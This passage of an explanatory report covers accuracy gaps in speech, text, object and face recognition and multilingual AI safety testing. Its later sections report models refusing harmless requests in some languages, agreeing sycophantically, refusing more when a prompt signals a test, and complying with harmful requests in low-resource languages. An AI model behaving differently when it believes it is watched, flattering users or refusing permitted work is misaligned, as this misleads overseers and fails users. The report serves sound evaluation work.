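Survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, models changed their answers depending on whether the prompt asked for an opinion or a prediction, and a request for help with a family quarrel differs even more from a survey question. Real conversations also vary in ways that a multiple-choice survey can't measure. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports that in an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations, Claude was warmer and more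 playful in Arabic and more candid about shortcomings in Dutch. The difference alone doesn't show whether Arabic speakers prefer that warmth.

A close match to public opinion isn't always desirable either. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that their scores measure how closely a model matches that opinion, which they don't treat as an ideal. Suppose most people in a country believe that men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce. A careers chatbot that agreed with them would serve women badly despite its high score. It would be more useful if it knew that many employers hold this view, warned a woman applying for a job about it, and still helped her apply.

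## Do systems that hear, read and see fail in the same way?

These systems largely fail in the same way. Speech recognisers, text readers, object recognisers and face-matching systems all tend to make more mistakes with languages, scripts and people that are rare in their training data. As with language models, the gaps vary enormously from one system to another, and in some tests the best systems have no measurable gap. Systems that use cameras also have problems that chatbots don't, such as poor lighting. Face matching depends on a single setting, the match threshold, which can produce very different false positive rates for different groups.

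### Counting the errors in a transcript

A speech recogniser turns a recording into numbers that describe its sounds, then predicts the text that best fits them. The standard score is the *word error rate*, which compares the system's transcript with a correct one. As *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains, it counts substitutions (a different word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word):

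word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says "please bring six spoons of fresh snow peas" and the system writes "please bring sick spoons fresh snow peas now". The system replaced "six" with "sick", dropped "of" and added "now". That makes three errors for eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5%. A system that adds many words can have an error rate above 100%.

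The *character error rate* works the same way, character by character. In this example it is 9 out of 42 characters, counting spaces, or 21%. It is usually the lower of the two rates, and it suits comparisons between languages because languages divide text into words differently.

Both scores treat every error alike, so writing "going to" for "gonna" can count as a larger error than getting the name of a medicine wrong. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech check whether names are transcribed correctly, although names carry much of the meaning. In tonal languages, a transcript can have the right letters but lose the tone that distinguishes one word from another. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends counting tone errors separately, along with errors in the click consonants of languages such as Xhosa and Zulu.

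### Accents within a language

In one of the best-known early studies, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that speech recognisers did worse for Black speakers than for white speakers in the United States. Many people expected larger models to fix such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they calculated the difference in average word error rate between the accent with the highest rate and a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British.

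The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English compared with mainstream American English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One was the Irish set, where the newest system's gap was back at the four-year average of about 9 points.

Newer systems sometimes did much worse than older ones. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had a word error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper for people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. Meta had designed MMS to cover more than 1,100 languages. Developers can easily miss a drop like this because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their own reports considered a range of accents.

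Metzger and colleagues compared systems from different developers, so these figures don't mean that any one company's product got worse, and anyone happy with Whisper could keep using it. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical non-standard accent. Still, *CARB* (November 2026), a more recent test, also found a gap. Error rates were roughly twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech, with ratios from 1.4 to 2.3 depending on the system.

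*Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) compares 16 categories of Chinese dialect. The dialects that were harder to identify also tended to have higher character error rates (correlation −0.76). *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested systems that write down individual sounds. It found no consistent difference between men and women, but among American speakers, error rates were highest for those with Latino and Asian accents.

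Transcription errors can also make people think less of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

Context helps a speech recogniser but introduces another kind of error. When the systems in *CARB* were given information about what the speaker was responding to, their word error rates fell by 2% to 8%, with the biggest gains for one-word answers and stronger accents. But the systems also "corrected" more of the speakers' mistakes. If a pupil said that the capital of Australia was Sydney, such a system might write "Canberra", and a teacher reading the transcript would not see the mistake.

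### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

In November 2025, Meta released speech recognition models that cover more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had supported. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models first learned general patterns from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech and then trained on transcribed recordings. Speakers of other languages can add their own by supplying a few transcribed recordings, although the results are less accurate than with full training. The table gives character error rates for the largest model.

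| Transcribed speech available for training | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages with a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | below 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

For about 350 languages in the last row, the model gets at least one character in ten wrong. If errors fell at random, an error rate of 18% would put at least one error in 63% of five-letter words (1 − 0.82⁵), compared with 15% at an error rate of 3.1%. Real errors cluster, so the true share of words with errors is probably lower, but many of these transcripts would need heavy correction.

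The type of recording matters as well as the amount. The model's average error rate is 1.9% on a collection of mainly religious recordings in 1,143 languages, and 6.2% on FLEURS, a test in 102 languages that include many of the world's largest. Clear readings of familiar texts are easier to transcribe, which may be why 83 languages of the Amazon region average 2.0% while 209 Indo-European languages average 9.1%. Someone phoning from a noisy street could expect more errors.

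Even so, this is a large improvement on earlier systems. In eight well-resourced languages, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 has a slightly lower error rate than Meta's model, 2.0% against 2.4%. But across 81 languages in FLEURS, Whisper averages 22.6% and Meta's model 5.6%. A buyer who compared them only in the eight large languages would miss this difference of 17 percentage points. The school that chooses between small language models by their English maths scores has a similar problem.

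Some versions of Meta's system also wrote the right sounds in the wrong script, especially in languages with little training data. Giving the model the names of the language and script largely solved this.

A system that covers more languages doesn't necessarily cover more accents. Meta tested the model's English on five datasets, none of which was specifically about accents. When Metzger and colleagues tested it on unscripted English from Korean speakers, its word error rate was 15.4 points higher than that of a system NVIDIA had released four months earlier.

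### Reading text from a page

Traditional software for reading printed or handwritten text does little more than recognise the shapes of characters. Many newer systems are *vision-language models*, which take in an image and write out the text one token at a time, as a chatbot does. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) compared several such models across scripts. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of them.

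| Script | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-OCR | LightOnOCR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Korean | 97.0 | 17.0 | 53.0 |
| Japanese | 95.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| Greek | 83.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Cyrillic | 79.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Chinese | 78.0 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Devanagari | 70.8 | 0.2 | 65.2 |
| Arabic | 36.8 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| Tamil | 7.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |

The three models score almost the same on Latin script but very differently on other scripts. GLM-OCR comes from a Chinese company and LightOnOCR-2 from a French one, which may help explain their scores in Chinese, though LightOnOCR-2 reads Japanese well.

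Qwen's output for Tamil pages was always in Tamil script, so the model identified the script, but it wrote the wrong text. An office worker who can't read Tamil would have no way of noticing the errors.

AI models can read Tamil script about as accurately as Devanagari. In *IndicVisionBench* (2025), Meta's Llama 4 had a character error rate of 8% in Tamil, compared with 7% in Marathi and 9% in Hindi, which both use Devanagari. Its error rate was 19% in Telugu, 45% in Malayalam and 89% in Odia. OpenAI's tokenizers also split Odia into far more tokens than Hindi or Telugu, and a shortage of Odia training data is a plausible cause of both problems.

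Vision-language models also tend to produce likely text instead of what is on the page. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering some characters in printed editions in Arabic and Ancient Greek. In both languages, all five vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than either of two traditional recognisers. On ordinary scans, the vision-language models sometimes repeated text endlessly or switched to another script, which the traditional recognisers never did.

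Speech recognisers correct a pupil's wrong answer for the same reason. Guessing the expected word does little harm when that word is right. But on a birth certificate or a land record, an unusual name or date may be exactly what somebody needs, and a fluent wrong guess is harder to spot than a garbled one. For such documents, an older type of recogniser that makes obvious errors may be safer.

### Household objects

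An object recogniser identifies what is in a photograph, often by choosing from a fixed list. Many researchers test these systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items from homes around the world, each labelled with the household's income.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six systems on this collection of household photographs, and all six did worse on items from poor homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Part of the reason is that objects such as dish soap look different from place to place. The surroundings differ too, so a system may fail to recognise a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

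Some of this gap probably comes from the test, as it did with translated questions. To use Dollar Street with systems trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, researchers have to match the two sets of labels. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matches "roof" with "tile roof", "home" with "manufactured home" and "salt" with "salt shaker". The test therefore marks a system wrong for not labelling a thatched roof "tile roof".

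*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) deals with this by adding two descriptions to each Dollar Street photograph, one of the object's function and one of the object itself. A straw mat labelled "bed" in the original collection is now described as both an "object used for sleeping" and a "straw mat". Evaluators can then credit a system for recognising the mat and test separately whether it identifies the mat as something people sleep on. The 2019 figures predate both this work and current vision-language models, so they are a poor guide to the size of today's gap.

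### One threshold, several error rates

A face-matching system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score is above the *match threshold*, the system reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more real ones.

The same threshold can give groups different false positive rates because two strangers from one group may typically get a higher score than two strangers from another. Suppose the scores of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, centred on 0.50 in group A and 0.55 in group B, and the threshold is 0.90. The threshold is then 4 standard deviations above the average for group A but only 3.5 above the average for group B. About 1 in 32,000 pairs of strangers from group A will match, compared with 1 in 4,300 from group B, so false matches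 are about seven times as common in group B.

Searching a database multiplies the risk of a false match. If p is the chance that two strangers match, the chance of at least one false match among 1,000 photographs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 3% for group A and 21% for group B.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured such differences in 2019 using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. Scientific American reported that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times as likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face as a white one. In database searches, the false positive rate was highest for African American women.

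Face recognition algorithms developed in Asian countries had no major difference in false positives between Asian and white faces, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. Developers in Asia probably train on more Asian faces, which suggests that the gap in other algorithms comes from training data and isn't inevitable. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that differences in false positives were also "undetectable" among the most accurate search algorithms.

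The tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compare each face recognition algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. They use a single threshold for each algorithm, at which it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers overall.

In face recognition, missed matches and false matches have different causes. NIST attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as a camera that underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin, or is at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Better photography can fix these errors, but it won't prevent false matches, which occur even in excellent photographs. One possible cause of false matches is that the training data contained too few people from a group, which would make them similar to a language model's mistakes in Telugu.

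### The UK's tests of police software

The best public example of the effect of a threshold is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the UK Home Office published in December 2025. The laboratory tested Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs. It compared photographs of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 custody images that had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

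The second column shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the database. The others show how often it returned a false match when the person wasn't.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
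| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about 4, but the difference between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points to 39. Reporting only the ratio would make the lower threshold look fairer, although that threshold produces far more false matches for everyone.

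Skin colour and lighting can't explain the whole pattern. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches is 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, the rate is higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. Groups with more false matches also don't always have more missed matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

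A false match could make someone in the database a suspect in place of the person in the photograph. Who is at risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the mix of people searched for matched UK arrest figures. White men account for 69% of arrests but would make up 29% of the false top matches. Asian men account for 7% of arrests but would make up 27% of the false top matches, and Black women account for 1% of arrests but would make up 9%.

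The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The laboratory tested a version from 2020. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Grother, who presents NIST's test results, lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

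The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors on the same photographs, for any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale). Even at a threshold low enough to give a 5% false positive rate, the only significant difference was between age groups. At a very high threshold, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

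A perfect score in this test doesn't guarantee perfect results in police use. Most of the test photographs were of good quality, while police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The police database also holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test database, so each search has proportionally more chances of a false match. Police may need a higher threshold to compensate.

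Live face recognition, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, had a different pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) used videos of the same volunteers walking through London crowds. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on the watchlist, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition varied slightly more by location and date, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus.

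The laboratory also found no significant difference in false alerts between groups at that threshold. But only three volunteers, none of them white, triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. Three cases are too few to show whether the groups differ. At a threshold of 50, there were more false alerts, and the differences between groups were significant.

### Face detection in exam software

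Software that monitors students during remote exams often uses *face detection*, which checks whether a face is visible, not whose it is. If the software misses a student's face, it may prevent the student from starting the exam or flag the recording as suspicious, which can lead to a false accusation of cheating.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined one product's results for about 357 students in four courses at the University of Louisville. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for instructor review.

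Students whose faces exam software fails to recognise are often told to find better light, but that doesn't always work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who was told the lighting was poor when he tried to take a practice bar exam. He tried again in the bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, and still couldn't sign in. In a Dutch discrimination case, a student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam objected that some people had to shine a lamp in their faces, according to *Response to RTL Nieuws*, a statement by the software's maker, Proctorio. The University of Wisconsin–Madison turned off one feature of its exam software after it failed to recognise several students with darker skin, American Libraries reported.

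Detection has improved since then, according to one developer. Klum and Smetters (2022) tested the exam software Respondus Monitor on about 45,000 videos and found 92 false positives. In a 2025 update, newer models produced 18 on the same videos, or 12 after allowing for poor lighting. The company ran the test itself, and reusing the same videos may have made the improvement look larger than it would on new ones. Eighteen errors are also too few to compare by skin tone. At that rate, a university that monitors 100,000 exams a year could expect about 40 false positives. It would have to record the affected students' skin tone to find out whether most of them had darker skin.

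## Do safety safeguards work equally well in every language?

No, but for some leading models the differences are small, and English isn't always the safest language. Small open-weight models are far less reliable in languages such as Somali and Twi, where they often produce an incoherent answer instead of a refusal. Including more languages in safety training can help. Tests for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, are still mostly in English.

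### How models learn to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good and bad answers. In a common method called *direct preference optimisation*, each example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

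Most public data for safety training and testing is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

Refusals learned in English can carry over to other languages if the model processes a harmful request similarly in each. But training may also tie refusals to particular English words. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts about demographic groups 169 times in English and never in Swahili. About 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The prompts were harmless, so in this case the model served Swahili speakers better. The researchers suspect that English wording triggered the refusals, though they couldn't inspect the model. Google's Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

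### Training in one language or twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues used *RefusEU*, a set of harmful requests and paired answers in 12 European languages, to test whether training in English is enough. They started with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests, then trained each on different mixtures of languages. The test had 1,400 requests per language, and automatic classifiers decided which answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

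| Safety training | 70B model, larger languages | 70B model, smaller languages | 8B model, larger languages | 8B model, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.17 | 68.69 | 59.77 | 58.99 |
| English only | 1.17 | 9.06 | 1.76 | 3.29 |
| Six larger languages | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| All except English | 1.17 | 2.86 | 1.36 | 2.89 |
| All 12 languages | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 5.98 |

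Safety training in English alone cut the 70B model's harmful answers from 68% to 5% across the 12 languages. But the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training in all 12 languages reduced the average to 0.47% and the Slovenian figure to 1.47%, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

The 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples as the English one, which may account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. The set in six larger languages had six times as many examples as the English one, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 11% of requests in Slovenian.

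The paper describes training in all 12 languages as the best option for both model sizes, but in its figures the 8B model gave more harmful answers after that training (3.52%) than after English-only training (2.52%). When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on one language at a time, English training carried over best to the other languages. After training only in Latvian, an average of 21% of the model's answers across the 12 languages were harmful. However, English-only training also reduced the share of replies in the user's own language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so users who don't read English may be unable to understand even a safe refusal.

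### A refusal signal inside the model

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small models for signs that English safety training had carried over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. As a model reads a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They treated the difference, *r*(English), as the model's refusal signal. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

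retained signal = [*r*(African language) · *r*(English)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was (10, 0) in English and (0.9, 5) in Twi. The retained signal would be 9 / 100, or 9%.

Of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages, 11 retained less than 10%, including six with negative values. The exception was Llama in Swahili, which retained 27%. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture made little difference to these figures.

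A low figure means the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts in Twi the way it does in English. It doesn't prove the model can't separate them at all, or that it will give a harmful answer. In the example above, harmful and harmless Twi prompts differ by 5 in the second number, which the formula ignores, and a model could in principle base its refusals on that difference. Researchers would need to alter the signal and check whether the answers change, which Oppong and colleagues recommend as future work.

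The models' behaviour only partly matched the signal. Native speakers found that Llama handled refusals comparatively well in Swahili, as its signal would suggest. But the researchers estimated that the models' average probability of producing a standard refusal phrase was about 3.6% in Hausa, where the signal was very weak, and only 0.2% in Swahili. Those estimates miss refusals worded differently or given in an unexpected language, so the true rates may be higher.

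Mistral complied with one harmful request in a coherent Swahili answer, so failure to understand the language can't explain every failure to refuse. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier research in which the signal did carry over between languages that had received safety training, so the weak signal may reflect missing training rather than a limit on what models can learn. All the models in the study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the measurements may have been distorted because tokenizers split Amharic so finely.

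### Nine governments' joint test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore led the exercise, working with government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

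The full English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. A model judge graded the answers, human annotators reviewed them, and the human verdict took precedence.

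One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Cantonese, which was tested on only part of the benchmark, unacceptable answers were about as common as in English.

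Both models did worst on prompts that tried to trick them, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these prompts only about half the time. But on privacy, English did worse, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the usual difference, but the institutes were still surprised that English did worse. The English answers often began with a warning but then gave information that could be seen as helping with the request.

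The model judge often accepted answers of this kind. Human annotators disagreed with it on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages, including English. The higher rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. If annotators accept 80% of answers and a judge disagrees with them on 15%, the judge's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

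The results are weak evidence about today's leading models because the two models tested are older and, according to the report, have 20 to 30 billion parameters. The institutes tested each language only once, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Most languages had few annotators, and local law complicated their work. For example, Canada's team assessed the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts did not describe anything illegal. Vij and colleagues present the figures as indicative because the main aim was to develop a shared way of testing.

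### Leading models

Some leading models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, repeating every request ten times. The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, were least safe in English. On average, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

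The 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models, because the researchers ran each model with several settings for how randomly it chooses its words. The 16 Grok configurations probably represent only four models. Still, the pattern doesn't seem to come from Grok misunderstanding Bengali and giving harmless responses by accident. Only 2.2% of the responses the researchers checked showed that the model had misunderstood, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages after they corrected for this.

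To separate possible causes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability that a model responds safely:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the added difficulty of this particular request in that language. α sets how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. If α is 1 and the part in square brackets is 2, the probability of a safe response is 88%. Raising τ by 1 lowers it to 73%.

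Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious mistranslations produced extreme values. τ tended to be high for requests involving physical harm and for languages with less text. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a request, models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single run is less reliable in those languages.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, shows how much the gap varies between models. Local people checked its scenarios, which were set in their own countries and included harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages and English. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the models' answers out of 100 for safety and for language quality.

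| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between languages is 2.1 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI made both the judge and Luna, the top-scoring model, which may have helped Luna's scores but wouldn't explain its small gap. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations tested.

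Many services also use a *guardrail model*, a separate program that screens messages for harmful content. Azime and colleagues tested guardrail models in African languages, and nearly half scored 53.1 or lower out of 100 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, little better than guessing. Some missed harmful requests, while others flagged harmless ones. The researchers then trained a small guardrail model on English and African-language examples, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

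Safety tests may also understate how much a model's safeguards differ between languages in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of harmful prompts in English and 66.8% in Telugu when the context suggested ordinary use. When the prompt stated that it was a test, the refusal rates rose to 91.5% and 85.9%, and the gap shrank from 14 points to less than 6. Gemma-3-27B refused more often in Telugu (91.5%) than in English (71.9%) when the context suggested ordinary use, but its gap also shrank when the prompt mentioned a test.

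### Incoherent answers and needless refusals

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is helping people do harm. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. A model judge sorted most of the answers, and Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the rest and checked a sample.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
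|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

The unclear answers were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Only nine of the 30 answers that complied were in coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Aya had a refusal gap of 78 points, yet it complied with fewer requests in Somali (4) than in English (17).

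These models are therefore less dangerous in Somali than their refusal rates suggest, but they aren't safe to rely on. Someone who writes to a chatbot about self-harm needs a clear reply, and a string of unrelated phrases fails them even if it contains nothing harmful. Azime and colleagues found the same problem in other African languages and warn that counting such answers as refusals makes a model look safer than it is.

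Dahir also tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Aya refused 34% of them, compared with 5% of harmful requests. The other three models each refused 12% or less, but only Gemma was helpful more than 2% of the time, at 32%. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates.

Leading models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, or about two, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu.

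### Agreeing too readily

A model can also mislead people by endorsing whatever they already believe, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models in 38 languages. It paired each statement of opinion with two fixed replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and checked which one the model rated as more probable. The table shows how often the models rated the agreeing reply as more probable. The last column covers five languages that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

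| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Five barely covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the increase as a failure of safety training, but some of it may come from poor comprehension. A model that couldn't read a language would pick the agreeing reply about half the time by chance, and many of the higher figures are close to 50%. Chance is less likely to explain the worst cases, in which several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

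The gap between well-covered and barely covered languages was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Models also tended to agree more often in languages whose text their tokenizers split into more pieces. Shah and colleagues treat this as evidence that the splitting is a cause, but the pattern could again reflect a shortage of training text. Gemma and Sarvam-M, whose developers worked on Indian languages, had almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, which include Hindi and Tamil. Better tokenizers, more training text or both could explain that.

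Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* found that, in real conversations, Claude was most accommodating in Arabic and most cautious in English, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude was also warmer in Arabic, and the difference in warmth was larger. Anthropic suggests that someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may get a different impression of its quality than someone who asks in Russian. Its researchers don't yet know what causes the variation.

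### Testing for the most serious risks

Developers also test whether a model could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out advanced cyberattacks. These tests are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Even for ordinary harms, most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The signatories of the New Delhi commitments also acknowledged this shortage in February 2026.

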